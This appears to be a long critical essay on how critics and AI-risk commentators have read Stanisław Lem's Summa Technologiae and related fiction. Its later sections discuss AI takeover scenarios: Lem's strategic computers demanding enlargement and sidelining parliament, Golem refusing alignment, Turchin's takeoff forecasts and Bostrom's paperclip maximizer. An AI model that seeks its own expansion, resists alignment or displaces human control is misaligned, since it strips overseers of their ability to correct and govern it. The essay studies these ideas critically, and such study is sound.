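Billings does not say how many people he asked, but the published history of the idea fits what he found. Besides von Neumann, Vinge credits the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge does not mention Lem in that account. The people at the summit had most likely come to Lem's subjects through other sources.

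### The paradox of control

Billings reconstructs Lem's argument as a self-defeating loop. Technology makes a society more secure, and a more secure society develops more technology, until it reaches the information barrier and enters a crisis from which it may never fully recover. Billings concludes in Nautilus that, if civilization is not to decay, "human obsolescence in one form or another is unavoidable". In his account, civilization can keep progressing only by automating thought, with information farms and superhuman artificial intelligence.

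Billings summarizes Lem accurately up to the crisis but then makes the outcome starker. In the Summa, a civilization may also retreat into an artificial world, and one that loses the game with nature may rise and fall for hundreds of years. At the end of "Return to Earth", Lem says he is not predicting the fall of civilization, because science will survive and only its explosive phase will end. Billings also presents the information farm and superhuman AI as parts of one solution, though Lem offers the farm as a way to manage without an artificial mind.

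Billings draws a paradox from this, which he says Lem expresses early in the book. To keep control of their fate, people must yield their agency to minds "exponentially more powerful" than their own, which they may never understand. Billings seems to mean the same pages at the end of chapter 2, where Lem says that a civilization acts as it has to, not as it wants to, and that people must develop cybernetics or the information barrier will hold science back.

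Lem therefore describes the compulsion but not a surrender of agency. He presents the intermediaries as a means of controlling the material world, and says that being cleverer than their designer does not make them "rebellious". He also calls it a fiction that technology will one day remove people from every field of activity.

At the end of chapter 4, Lem does suggest that people may lose control by drifting into following a machine's advice, but he does not say that they should. In "Cybernetics and Sociology" he writes that society "cannot give up the burden of having to decide about its own fate" for the sake of a regulator. Billings's "must" could mean that people will be driven to hand over control or that they ought to, and Lem's text supports only the first reading.

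### Lem against Silicon Valley

Billings nevertheless thinks Lem is fundamentally different from Silicon Valley's futurists, who in his view were selling gadgets, investments and slogans about disruption. Lem asked whether technology controls humanity, what limits human knowledge, and what people would want if they could have nearly anything.

The last of these questions is prominent in chapter 2, and Billings is right that such a question would not fit into a startup's business plan. Lem doubts that a consumer paradise, with every whim satisfied immediately, would make people happy, and expects it to end in spiritual stagnation. He says that a society gives meaning to the life of each member, and asks what gives meaning to a whole civilization. He answers that a civilization has to supply its own meaning once it is free from the struggle for basic needs.

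Billings contrasts the summit with the poverty he saw around it. Beggars sat along the pavement on his way there, and during a break he came across a homeless man defecating between two well-kept bushes. The mortgage crisis that nearly brought down the world's financial system a year later had already begun. After two more summits, in 2008 and 2009, Billings was less impressed by the growth of computing power than by that of inequality and environmental damage. He asks in Nautilus how useful a superintelligent computer would be during a storm surge or without a steady supply of electricity.

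Billings writes that Lem could speak to this experience, but he takes his evidence mostly from works other than the Summa. In the memoir *Highcastle*, Lem compares the people around him to ants bustling in an anthill while a boot hangs over it, and in a New Yorker essay he says the war taught him how fragile all systems are. The Summa alone would support Billings less well. Frelik mainly complained that Lem ignores the social and economic conditions in which people develop technology, and Billings accuses the technologists of much the same neglect.

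Lem raises the objection himself in the book's first paragraph, where he admits that it looks ridiculous to seek out the problems of our great-great-grandsons when we can hardly cope with our own. His only defence is that writing about tomorrow is the one thing he can do.

### Optimism, and the voice of Golem

Billings thinks Lem's main weakness, which the transhumanists share, is a "fervent faith" beneath his dispassionate surface that people will always strive to improve and will plunge heroically into a future that transforms them. Lem admits that humanity might instead become complacent and die out, but Billings thinks he can scarcely bear the thought.

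There is some truth in this. Prisco quotes a passage in which Lem says that our descendants will never decide to let things stay as they are. But in chapter 2, Lem says civilizations keep moving because they are compelled to, which takes no heroism. He also discusses complacency quite calmly. He reports that the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner counted "degeneracy" among the things that extinguish intelligent life on other planets, and Lem thinks a consumer paradise would lead to it fairly quickly.

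Billings takes his main evidence from *Golem XIV*. Near the end of the Nautilus essay he quotes the computer telling its human audience that they will cast aside their history and all that remains of natural humanity, and that "in casting off man, man will save himself". Billings knows that some readers would think it foolish to take a character's opinion for the author's, but he finds it inescapable that this is "the human voice of Lem" and gives no further argument for it.

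A comparison with the Summa is more useful here than Lem's own remarks about his fictional geniuses, which do not settle the matter. In chapter 2, Lem says in his own voice that man will give up his "entire animal heritage" for a better design, which is the first half of Golem's prophecy. He does not promise, as Golem does, that man will save himself by doing so. In "Scientific Myths", he says that what people have to do to fulfil such dreams can look as much like a defeat as a victory. The charge of optimism therefore depends on the promise that Golem adds. Even Golem is guarded about it, calling the change a leap into the abyss that offers "a challenge, if not a beauty".

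### Searle on science and religion

Rick Searle had not heard of the Summa until he read Billings. His essay, *Summa Technologiae, or why the trouble with science is religion*, appeared on the blog Utopia or Dystopia on 22 November 2014. He recommends both Billings and Prisco before discussing the book.

Of the three, Searle summarizes chapter 4 most accurately, from the shortage of scientists to the black box that runs a society. He replaces Lem's example of a man jumping over a ditch with one of his own four-year-old learning to throw a football.

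Searle is not sure that Lem is right, but he finds "much more meat" in Lem's argument than in singularity believers' claims about exponential trends, because Lem allows that science may reach a limit it can never pass. Searle identifies the main difference between Lem and Vinge better than Billings does. Vinge assumes that technological progress will keep accelerating, while Lem starts from a growth rate that cannot last.

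Searle also admires Lem's comparison of a mathematician to a mad tailor, who makes clothes without knowing who will wear them and cares only that they are consistent. Some of the clothes would fit octopuses, trees, butterflies or people, and a great many would fit nothing at all. Utopia or Dystopia uses the comparison to explain why mathematics can describe the world so well when nobody designed it for that purpose: some of the clothes happen to fit. Searle contrasts this view with that of the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that every mathematical structure is real. He adds that Lem wanted scientists to learn nature's own language because of this view of mathematics.

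The religion in Searle's title comes from chapter 7. He quotes a passage in which a designer wants to fill an artificial universe with intelligent beings who never suspect that it is artificial. If the designer barricades the exit, the beings will look for a way out, so he must make the exit's existence "impossible to guess".

This reminds Searle of René Descartes, who imagined at the beginning of modern science that a powerful demon might have made the whole visible world an illusion. Descartes escaped this doubt because he could be certain that he was thinking. Searle believes Lem has brought the demon back. He also calls the simulation hypothesis the only scientifically fashionable form of creationism. Nobody can refute it, because missing evidence may mean only that the designer hid it well.

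That is a strong objection to the simulation idea, but it hardly applies to Lem, who asks how somebody might build such a world and does not claim to live in one. In chapter 5 he compares asking where the supernatural world is now to asking where the sewing machine was before there were people. He answers that it was nowhere, though one could have been built. He takes ideas from religion and treats them as tasks for engineers. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski, quoted in Lem.pl's *chaos and order*, partly shares Searle's view. He calls the book an "atheistic paradigm" in which Reason replaces God and drives evolution towards mysterious goals of its own.

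Searle's moral objection is stronger. He says that people who imagine themselves as creators repeat the failings that believers once held against God. Lem took that complaint seriously. Rothfork, in *Lem*, an essay on the novel *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub*, quotes an interview in which Lem calls himself an atheist "for moral reasons", because the world seemed to him so painfully put together that he preferred to believe nobody had made it on purpose. A designer who traps feeling creatures in a world and hides the way out would deserve the same reproach, but in the lines Searle quotes, Lem discusses only how to hide it well.

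Billings and Searle seem to disagree about whether Lem was religious in spite of himself, but they are mostly talking about different parts of religion. Billings is writing about the promise of salvation when he says Lem was not seduced by quasi-religious ideas of immortality, endless growth or cosmic purpose. Searle thinks Lem never escaped from religious myth, meaning the idea of a creator.

### How strongly they state their claims

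All three writers prefer Lem to singularity enthusiasts because he is more aware of what could go wrong. None of the three mentions Lem's conclusion that a society run by a machine is undesirable, although it is his plainest statement about handing over control.

Prisco, Billings and Searle differ in how much of the singularity they attribute to Lem. Prisco credits Lem with a concept of it but not with enthusiasm for it. Billings writes in Nautilus of Lem's "explorations of The Singularity", as if the term were Lem's own, and says that for Lem it was more of a question mark than an opportunity. Searle never says that Lem had such a theory, but he does say, summarising Billings, that the singularity believers of Silicon Valley have largely repackaged ideas that Lem worked out first. Billings's experience at the summit suggests that they did not know the book, and so could hardly have repackaged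 it.

The label has also circulated without Prisco's concession. Lem's official website, Lem.pl, reprints one paragraph of Prisco's review under the heading "Lem's grim, sober Singularity". The paragraph is about the words Lem invented and contains none of the quotations that Prisco offered as evidence. Higher on the same page, the site prints the passage about the Book of Technology at length, including the words "over his organism".

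## Media and technology theorists: Evgeny Morozov and Bogna Konior

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born critic of the technology industry, quoted only one sentence of the *Summa* in "The rise of data and the death of politics", an essay the Guardian published on 20 July 2014. That sentence states the conclusion that Prisco, Billings and Searle passed over, that a society should not hand its decisions to a machine. Bogna Konior, the media theorist whose translations differ from Zylinska's, has used the book to develop a theory of technology, first in a 2023 chapter and then in her 2025 essay *Existential Technologies*.

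### Morozov and the cybernetic regulator

Morozov writes about algorithmic regulation, a term he takes from the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. O'Reilly wanted governments to work more like spam filters. They would decide on a result, constantly measure whether they were getting it, and let software adjust the rules as the data came in. Phones, cars and household sensors would supply many of the measurements.

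Morozov objects that such a system treats the effects of a problem but not its causes, a contrast he borrows from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben. For example, a phone that nudges its owner to walk more may reduce obesity a little without anyone having to argue about wages or the food industry. An account of Morozov's earlier work by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, describes his fear that powerful data-processing systems would nudge people's decisions in directions that governments and companies had chosen. He returned to the subject in *Big Data; Small Politics*, a talk at Santa Clara University.

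Near the end of the Guardian essay, Morozov quotes a sentence from "Cybernetics and Sociology" in chapter 4, where Lem writes that society cannot escape the burden of deciding its own fate by sacrificing its freedom to a "cybernetic regulator". Morozov introduces it as part of a critique of cybernetics. That is fair to the section, but a reader who knew only this essay would hardly guess that Lem admired cybernetics and wrote most of the book in its language.

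In the same section, Lem warns that a regulator unable to change private ownership might have to keep order by force. This warning is close to Morozov's point about causes and effects and would have helped him more.

The quotation fits Morozov's argument less well in another respect, because Lem objected to a machine in charge of a whole society, not to machines with narrower tasks. O'Reilly's regulators are small and numerous, and Lem's objection probably wouldn't apply to most of them individually. The end of chapter 4, where systems brought in to oversee a few processes come to regulate almost everything, describes Morozov's worry better. But Lem doubts there that people could refuse, so the passage is of little use to a writer who wants his readers to refuse.

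Morozov also considers who runs the regulator, which Frelik found missing from the *Summa*. He expects technology companies and government officials to make the decisions between them. This addition makes Lem's warning more useful, because the warning no longer depends on a single giant machine that nobody has built.

### A theorist, not a spokesman for Poland

Konior's chapter appeared in *Imagining AI*, an Oxford University Press collection on how different countries picture intelligent machines. The editors, Cave and Dihal (2023), wanted to draw attention to visions of AI from outside Hollywood and the small, mostly white, male and American group that shapes much of the technology. CommBox's library entry, *Imagining AI*, lists the chapter under "Europe". A Polish book from 1964 seems to suit the editors' aim well, but Konior had reservations about this sort of project.

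Konior (2023) rejects two ways of reading Lem, which she calls the "AI ethics" and "area studies" approaches. The first would mean searching the *Summa* for moral guidance on building AI, and the second would mean treating it as a document about its region. She notes that scholars sometimes describe non-Western traditions as more pluralistic, relational or ethical than Western science, and hope to use them to make Western AI more harmonious. She thinks this exoticizes those traditions. In her view, nobody has tried it with Eastern Europe because the region does not seem foreign enough. People have argued for at least two centuries about whether Poland belongs to the East or the West.

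Konior argues that the *Summa* would disappoint them anyway, because Lem examines technology's role in human evolution with detachment and does not set out to judge it. The book therefore "cannot be used to redeem perceived sins of 'Western AI'". She prefers to read him as a theorist alongside Marshall McLuhan, Donna Haraway and Hayles, who all ask how technology changes basic assumptions about what a human being is. She thinks Central and Eastern Europe has yet to produce serious media theory of this kind, as opposed to studies of news media and political economy.

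Much of the *Summa* came from the West, which is a simpler reason why it cannot correct the faults of Western AI. Lem took the intelligence amplifier from Ashby, the self-running steel mill from Beer and the test for consciousness from Turing, all of them British. Konior is right to reject treating Lem as a regional alternative, and the book's sources support her at least as well as its tone does.

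Konior is less convincing about ethics when she writes that Lem "even discards human-centred ethics as a relevant perspective". That may describe his manner in the opening chapters, but in chapter 4 he calls rule by machine undesirable and says that decisions should stay in human hands, which sounds like human-centred ethics. Konior gives a more accurate account in *Existential Technologies*, where she calls the *Summa* "a peculiar morality tale" and grants that it deals with the danger of leaving too much to machines, economic and political injustice, and the excesses of consumer culture.

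Konior also says in the chapter that each of Lem's eight chapters recasts theological questions as technological problems. This reading fits "Prolegomena to Omnipotence" and "The Creation of Worlds" well, since their titles make the connection almost explicit, but it fits chapter 4 less well, because the argument there depends on the number of scientists.

### Functional and existential technologies

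The 2025 essay begins with the tendency to imagine the future as more of the present, which is a difficulty in all futurology. Konior quotes Lem's joke that a caveman would have expected the future to contain huge, magnificently hewn stones. In a note, she allows that the caveman would have been right in a sense, since the computers around us are hewn stones. Darwin's theory explains why some forms of life appear and persist. Konior thinks technology still lacks a comparable theory, and she offers a distinction that one might use.

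Konior defines functional technologies as those that people use on one another, to help or to harm, such as medicine, weapons, mass media, transport, surveillance and energy supply. Whether a given use is good or bad is usually fairly clear. Existential technologies alter the course of a civilization or a species. They affect whether people survive, what they survive as, and whether their descendants could still call themselves "us". Konior thinks they may not fit present moral categories at all, because they can abolish the ideals people would judge them by. Her main example is language, which changed selfhood, thought and memory.

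Konior's idea starts from a sentence in Lem's first chapter, which she translates as "humans have not yet grown". She asks what follows if the technologies that make people grow, that is, become noble, differ from those they use to do good or harm to each other. A way of developing technology might then be noble yet morally obscure.

Konior finds some support elsewhere in the book for not ranking usefulness highest. Lem calls providing shelter and security mandatory, but "only a preparation for the maturity exam". He remarks that humans, as their own apologists, are mainly the ones who believe they rule the Earth, and that they are about as helpless against earthquakes or a large meteor as they were in the last ice age. Keeping a whole planet stable would be an early task for a young civilization. So Konior does not look down on functional technologies, because a civilization needs them before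 it can have any other kind.

She then describes two groups of existential technologies. Gnostic technologies, named after Lem's gnostic machine, automate science by detaching it at least partly from human understanding. She thinks they already exist in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until it performs well on examples. Her cases include AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, as well as programs that search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life and programs that look for patterns in the songs of birds and whales. Lem also imagined machines for philosophy, which nobody has built yet, that would simulate a world based on a particular philosopher's propositions.

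The other group of technologies changes bodies, reproduction and identity. Konior calls them anthropoforming, a word she borrows from the theorist Helen Hester. Anthropoforming makes humans fit for hostile conditions, whereas terraforming would make another planet fit for humans. Pregnancy is a natural example, since the mother's immune system has to adapt to tolerate a genetically different being. Konior draws on the *Summa* for cloning, which would make a person's identity relative to the original and the copies, and for machine matchmakers that would influence who has children with whom. She also takes from it a plan for the "next model of *Homo sapiens*", which Lem would spread over centuries or even millennia so that no generation differed sharply from the one before.

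Konior sees the beginnings of all this in dating apps, romantic relationships with chatbots, voice clones and digital replicas of the dead. She adds gene editing and in vitro gametogenesis, a technique for making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells such as skin cells, which could give a child one, three or four genetic parents. She says the barrier is now social rather than scientific. That is plausible for voice clones, but when she wrote, nobody had produced a human child from a skin cell, and the difficulty was still scientific.

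### How much of the theory is in the book

Konior calls rereading the *Summa* through this framework "a somewhat arbitrary task", because the book contains many hypotheses and she has to choose among them. She says that Lem mentions the gnostic machine only "in two short passages" and never returns to the thought about human growth.

Konior's admission about the gnostic machine barely weakens her theory. The term is rare, but the idea of knowledge that nobody understands also appears in Lem's discussions of the information barrier, the black box and information farming. Anthropoforming also has broad support in the book, since Lem spends much of his last chapter on rebuilding the human body and part of chapter 6 on altering personalities. Both groups rest on far more of the book than Konior quotes. However, she does not show that Lem put them together or contrasted them with medicine and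 weapons, and the heading she gives them is her own.

That heading depends on the sentence about growth, which supports it only weakly because in context the sentence mainly serves as a contrast to control of the Sun. Konior concedes that there is a more obvious reading, in which people would become noble through the same technologies that increase their capacity for good and evil. The sentence could also be read more plainly to mean that growing in stature has nothing to do with technology and people haven't done it.

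Language makes the problem worse. If existential technologies make people grow, and language is the main example, then people had grown long before anyone could write a book about it, and Lem's "not yet" would be false. Konior could reply that existential technologies change people without necessarily ennobling them, which seems to be what she means later in the essay. But then the sentence about nobility no longer explains what makes a technology existential.

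Konior also says that it may take millennia to see which kind a technology belongs to, and that one kind may be nested inside the other. These cautions are sensible, but they make her present-day examples premature. Biologists use AlphaFold to look for drugs, which is functional by her definition. By her own account, people in the distant future will have to judge whether it also changes the human species.

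AlphaFold is also an odd example of a gnostic machine. Lem's machine produces theories that people cannot read, but AlphaFold produces the shape of a protein, which a biologist can view and compare with experimental results. AlphaFold is a black box in Lem's terms, since people cannot easily follow how it reaches its answer. The difference between the two machines affects how much control people lose, because they can test an answer without understanding how it was reached, whereas an unreadable theory gives them much less to test. Konior comes close to this point in a note, where she says that in the strict sense AlphaFold does not know anything, and that knowledge appears only when people interpret and check its output. She prefers a broader view, though, in which a network of people and tools produces knowledge.

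Her phrase "noninterpretable deep learning" is also slightly overstated, since researchers have identified some of what goes on inside such networks. Lem overstated the obscurity of his black boxes in the same way.

Some of the essay's emphasis on the "inhuman" probably has sources other than Lem. In Tay and Konior's *Let the outside in*, a conversation with the artist Brandon Tay, Konior mentions the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a 1990s group of theorists who insisted that technology has its own agency. She closes *Existential Technologies* in a similar spirit, urging readers to keep "pushing toward alienation, artificiality, the unknown, and the inhuman". Lem wrote calmly that he expected people to become very strange to us, but the passages Konior quotes do not show him recommending it.

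### Lem against MacAskill

Konior's main opponent is the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, whose *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the best-known defence of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. MacAskill compares humanity to an "imprudent teenager" who has most of life ahead and may ruin it through carelessness. As Konior reads him, he assumes that people can see which technologies lead to good outcomes, that they can choose between them, and that technological progress should by default make the world better.

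Konior counters this with Lem's remark that there is no morality outside history. Lem says that we still somewhat resemble the Sumerians of five thousand years ago, but that the morality of the Levalloisians, toolmakers of the Old Stone Age, would terrify us. Life on Earth in 500 million years is unlikely to share our ethical commitments, so Konior doubts anyone today can work out what would be good for it.

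To show that good intentions also go astray, Konior takes an example from the sociologist Max Weber. He argued that Protestants saved money because they rejected worldly pleasure, and so helped create the capital and work habits from which consumer capitalism grew. Konior quotes Lem's view that civilization "does not function as it wishes, but as it must", and adds that people move alongside technology like moles in the dark.

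MacAskill has good answers to most of this. Engineered diseases and AI that escapes human control are among the dangers he fears most, so he does not think that technology improves the world by default. He also does not assume that present morality is correct. He discusses the abolition of slavery at length, thinks it might easily not have happened, and concludes that people should avoid locking in today's values so that later generations can find better ones. Lem's remark about the Levalloisians could serve as a premise of that argument. When the consequences are unclear, MacAskill advises people to do what looks good under many different assumptions, keep their options open and try to learn more.

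MacAskill also shares Lem's worry about running out of scientists. In a chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that each advance takes more research effort than the last, so progress will slow when the population, and with it the supply of researchers, stops growing. Konior rightly presents the slowdown of science as one of Lem's fears for civilization, but she doesn't mention that MacAskill, the philosopher she contrasts with Lem, fears it too.

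Weber's example shows that a religious movement can bring about the opposite of what it wanted, but not that preventing a nuclear war is as likely to do harm as good. If unforeseen consequences made all long-term aims pointless, they would count equally against Konior's advice to "lean into our fatalism" and push towards the inhuman, because people might also do that on purpose and regret it.

Several of the passages she translates fit MacAskill's view better than hers. Lem writes that nobody can make discoveries and avoid responsibility for the consequences, and that whoever gains the power to decide will carry a burden that evolution never had. He also says people must master the flood of information and regulate even the growth of knowledge, so that civilization gains room for manoeuvre and "can steer its own path". The people whose powers have grown while they themselves have not are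 also very much like MacAskill's teenagers, and the maturity exam is a similar image. Majewski, whose study is subtitled *Stanisław Lem's Technological Utopia*, reads the book in much the same way.

Konior still has one argument that I would not expect a longtermist to dispose of quickly.

Existential technologies change the beings whose welfare a longtermist has to compare. The inhabitants of some futures may differ from us so much that we cannot tell whether they are doing well. MacAskill's advice to keep options open helps less here than elsewhere, because Lem's gradual plan for a new *Homo sapiens* could permanently replace the old one over a thousand years without any generation taking a step that looked irreversible.

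At the end of the essay Konior says that Lem, and perhaps the whole Eastern European intellectual legacy, offers an "antidote" to longtermism. She argues that people who lived through occupation and the collapse of utopian projects learned early that history does not steadily improve. This is in some tension with her chapter of two years earlier, where she was glad to treat Lem as a theorist and not as a regional voice. She guards against the objection by saying that such insights apply to everyone and that some people merely reach them sooner. Even so, she is now using an eastern tradition to correct a Western error, which is close to the use of "non-Western" thought that she had criticised.

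### Benjamin Bratton and the spread of interest

Konior published *Existential Technologies* with Antikythera, a think tank for the philosophy of computation. Its director is Benjamin Bratton, an American theorist who teaches at the University of California, San Diego. Bratton has helped bring Lem to designers, artists and technologists, though at first through *Solaris*.

In November and December 2020 he taught one of the Lem Seminars, a series named after the *Summa*. e-flux's *Summa Technologiae (The Lem Seminars)* (2020) lists his three sessions under the title "The Planetarity of Intelligence: Materialism and Illusion on the Surface of Solaris". Konior's 2023 chapter quotes a text of his from the same year, in which he calls the novel's ocean a "big alien brain". She was a guest speaker at the seminars, according to the project's website.

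The Adam Mickiewicz Institute's *Summa Technologiae 2021* (2021) credits the seminar series to the curator Julieta Aranda and the institute, a Polish body that promotes the country's culture abroad, so Bratton did not start it. Each seminar had at most fifteen places. e-flux's *Summa Technologiae (The Lem Seminars)* (2021), the programme of the closing conference, does not list Bratton among the speakers.

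By 2024 the website of his think tank, Antikythera, was crediting Lem with a distinction between instrumental technologies, which give people new tools for changing the world, and existential technologies, which reveal things that people could not have known before. Princeton University's *Antikythera*, a notice for a lecture in April 2024, introduced the same distinction with the words "As Stanisław Lem once put it". Neither text gives a source in Lem's work.

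A year later Konior presented a very similar distinction as her own proposal, developed from a passing remark by Lem. Antikythera's existential technologies change what people can know, so they match Konior's gnostic group but leave out the remaking of bodies. She and Bratton had plenty of opportunity to discuss the idea. According to *Bogna Konior*, a short Goethe-Institut profile, she was an affiliate researcher at Antikythera in 2024 and edited a book on AI in China with Bratton and Anna Greenspan. It is unclear which of them thought of the distinction first. Konior's account of its origin is more reliable because she quotes Lem's sentence and admits how far she has gone beyond it, whereas the think tank's website credits Lem with a theory he probably never stated.

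To some extent, the pairing has remained in use without the attribution. A later Antikythera page uses the phrase "instrumental and existential implications of planetary computation" as the programme's own. *Antikythera at MIT*, a symposium announcement on e-flux, says that computation may matter less as a tool than as an "epistemological technology", for what it reveals about how the world works. Bratton may have drawn more from the *Summa* than this one distinction. The encyclopedia article *Benjamin H. Bratton* names Lem among the thinkers with whom he agrees that technology evolves somewhat as living things do, which is the subject of the *Summa*'s second chapter.

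On 6 December 2025 Bratton recommended the *Summa* directly in a social media post, calling it "The most amazing book you have never heard of". At least one person read the book because of the post and wrote an essay about it for the online magazine 421. The essayist admires Lem's method more than his forecasts, but still lists many of the forecasts as fulfilled, from search engines to nanotechnology, and describes the recommendation systems of Netflix and Spotify as applied "ariadnology". The essay presents intellectronics as a symbiosis of brains and machines, like today's neural implants, which is narrower than what Lem meant. Its headline places the book in the Soviet Union, although Lem wrote it in Poland.

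## Journalists and AI-risk commentators since 2016

The novelist Rivka Galchen's essay "Thinking About A.I. with Stanisław Lem", published in *The New Yorker* in 2024, was written for people who had recently started talking to chatbots. Few other English discussions of the *Summa* have probably had as many readers. Galchen takes from Lem the ideas that people tend to ask the wrong questions about the future, and that a machine ten thousand times smarter than people would reach that level by learning rather than by following better algorithms.

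A good example of a wrong question is whether engineers could copy a human brain. Lem thought they could but wouldn't bother. He thought it more useful to ask what happens to a society that depends on machines it cannot check. Galchen's first point is therefore fair to him, and it gives readers a better way to read the book than checking which predictions came true. The point also applies to Lem himself, who wrote at length about how chemists might grow theories from molecules, a question nobody has needed to answer in the sixty years since.

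The figure of ten thousand seems to come from Lem's intelligence amplifier, but there it is an IQ score, about a hundred times the average, not a multiple. The contrast between learning and algorithms needs more care, because a machine that learns also follows an algorithm, though it lacks step-by-step instructions for the task itself. Lem understood this, and late in chapter 4 he describes a machine that learns to recognise images under the control of "a relatively simple algorithm".

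### Did Lem foresee deep learning?

That description is the best evidence in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, an April blog essay by Brown (2026). Brown argues that Lem was convinced people would evolve machine intelligence rather than design it, and so anticipated the deep learning revolution.

The machine Lem describes is the perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Light sensors send signals through random connections to a set of artificial neurons. The machine multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines its answer. When the answer is wrong, a simple rule changes the weights a little. After enough examples, the machine can tell some digits or letters apart without being given descriptions of them. Deep learning uses many layers of similar units and a better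 rule for changing the weights.

Lem also argues that a device that works only approximately would model thought better, at least in the early stages, than one that decides what is true and false strictly by logic. Evolution produced approximate devices first, he reasons, so they must have been easier to make. He adds that future perceptrons may "perhaps" bring people closer to understanding intuition.

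Brown finds this prescience astounding. Some of the credit belongs to Rosenblatt, since Lem was reporting on a machine that already existed, as he did with Ashby's amplifier and Beer's steel mill. But Lem picked it out when, as Brown points out, most people in the field thought explicit rules were more promising. He also left the passage in the 1974 edition, the one Zylinska translated. By then the American researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a well-known book on what simple perceptrons could not do, and interest in perceptrons had fallen. Lem may still have believed in the idea, or he may just not have revised the page.

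"Convinced" is too strong, however. Brown quotes a passage in which Lem calls the black box approach "only a hypothetical possibility" for the time being, as well as Lem's 1991 admission that he had been "not even entirely sure what I was trying to accomplish" in the book.

Brown also treats learning and evolution as the same thing, which is a bigger problem. Training usually adjusts a single network little by little, whereas evolution produces many variants and discards most of them. His comparison is sound to the extent that both can produce a working system nobody planned in detail, which is mainly what he has in mind. But he also quotes the end of the book, where Lem prefers a "chromosomal" model to a "brain" model. Perceptrons are brain models, since Rosenblatt built them from imitation neurons. Lem's conclusion therefore supports information farming rather than neural networks, and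 the two passages together make a weaker case than the perceptron passage alone.

Brown also says that Lem's giant gramophone resembles today's chatbots. The designer's later models, which have a memory, are more like chatbots than the first one is.

### Minds unlike ours

Brown also claims that Lem expected evolved machine intelligence to be profoundly alien. He supports this with the section of chapter 4 in which Lem denies that there will be artificial people or a revolt of thinking machines, because both ideas assume that machines will think as people do. Brown compares this with what AI researchers call jaggedness, the tendency of language models to do very well at some hard tasks and badly at some easy ones.

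The comparison is apt, and more modest than Prisco's use of the same section as evidence of a singularity. It does not establish much about superintelligence, though, because a pocket calculator is jagged too. For that subject, Brown turns to *Golem XIV*. In the novel, the military tries to instil fixed values in its computers, including the national interest, the principles of the American constitution and obedience to the President. The attempt fails, and Brown remarks that Golem refuses to be aligned. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.)

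*Golem XIV* is a strange text to use as a warning, because its fictional introduction says that Golem cares nothing for power and so humanity is in no danger of a takeover. Many writers on AI risk would reply that a machine indifferent to people could still be dangerous if it needed the same resources they do. Golem, which shares only curiosity with its makers, happens to want only to think.

Brown leaves out a case from the Summa that would have been a better example. The machine in "The Dangers of Electrocracy" does harm by pursuing the goal its designers gave it. That is also an alignment problem, and arguably a more instructive one, because the designers seem to have succeeded.

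### The strategic computers of 1959

Lem's name reached the AI-risk community earlier through a different book. On 6 February 2016 the Russian futurist Alexey Turchin, writing as avturchin (2016), posted *AI safety in the age of neural networks and Stanislaw Lem 1959 prediction* on LessWrong, a discussion site with many contributors who worry about AI.

Turchin asked how fast AI would improve once it could work on itself. In a hard takeoff, one system gets far ahead of all others within days or weeks. In a slow takeoff, this takes years. He expected neural networks to produce a slow takeoff, for three main reasons. A network's knowledge is spread over its weights, so even the network itself cannot identify what to change. Training a successor takes far more computing power and data than running the original, and it often fails. And a system that cut itself off from the world would miss the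 new data and ideas its rivals were using. He expected no single system to get far ahead, and thought two large ones might compete, perhaps one American and one Chinese. He expected this period to last ten to twenty years, with a hard takeoff possible afterwards.

The prediction comes from *The Investigation*, a detective novel Lem published in 1959. In the passage Turchin quotes, a scientist named Sciss recalls his reasoning in 1946, at the start of the nuclear arms race. Both sides would eventually have missiles that could end the world in about twenty minutes. Since the race could not stop there, the next thing to improve would be the commander's brain. Human brains could not be improved, so each side would build a strategic computer. As in chess, a machine that looked ten moves ahead would always beat one that looked eight or nine ahead, so each side would need a bigger machine than the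 other's.

Sciss then explains how people lose control. To plan well, the computer needs more and more information about society, and its plans affect society more and more. It may decide that the country should produce more of a certain steel and request loans to pay for it. If parliament stops to debate the loans, the enemy may take the lead in that minute, so eventually parliament has to go. The computer's first demand is that people make it larger. In the end, two growing brains face each other across the ocean and people are their pawns. Sciss says he proposed an agreement whatever the consequences, because even ruin would be better than that game.

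This resembles the end of chapter 4 of the *Summa*, where people drift into obeying machines they brought in to help. Lem simply assumes there that people would not accept a less productive economy to keep control, but in the novel Sciss says they couldn't, because the other side would win. The computer's demand to grow is also closer to present-day fears about AI than anything the economic regulators do in the *Summa*, since none of them asks to be made more intelligent.

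The passage gives Turchin's forecast little support. Sciss's computers depend on loans that a parliament could hold up, which suits a slow takeoff, but he doesn't say how quickly a machine could improve itself or mention neural networks. The forecast therefore depends on Turchin's own reasons. One commenter disputed these, arguing that neural networks would have to change so much on the way to human-level intelligence that their present weaknesses were no evidence about the future. It is also debatable whether Lem made a prediction at all, since the words belong to a character who looks proud of himself and insists, in the post's translation, that "this is not a forecast".

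### Lem and Nick Bostrom

Other commentators also turn to Lem's fiction first. *Letter from an unplugged region of my mind* (2026), an essay about reading and writing in the age of AI, repeatedly returns to the image of a dead mind. It traces the image to *The Invincible*, Lem's novel in which a device lets people explore the mind of someone who has just died.

The most direct academic comparison between Lem and the AI-risk literature also draws on his fiction. In *The Future of AI*, Krzanowski and Polak (2021), philosophers at the Pontifical University of John Paul II in Kraków, look for warnings in five stories from *The Cyberiad*. They connect one story with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything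 within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them.

Krzanowski and Polak choose Lem's story "Trurl's Machine", in which Trurl builds a huge thinking machine that insists two and two make seven. When he insults it, it tears itself from its foundations and chases him across the country. They conclude that a superintelligent system might have a logic people cannot follow and goals people do not share, and that some version of the paperclip factory is quite possible.

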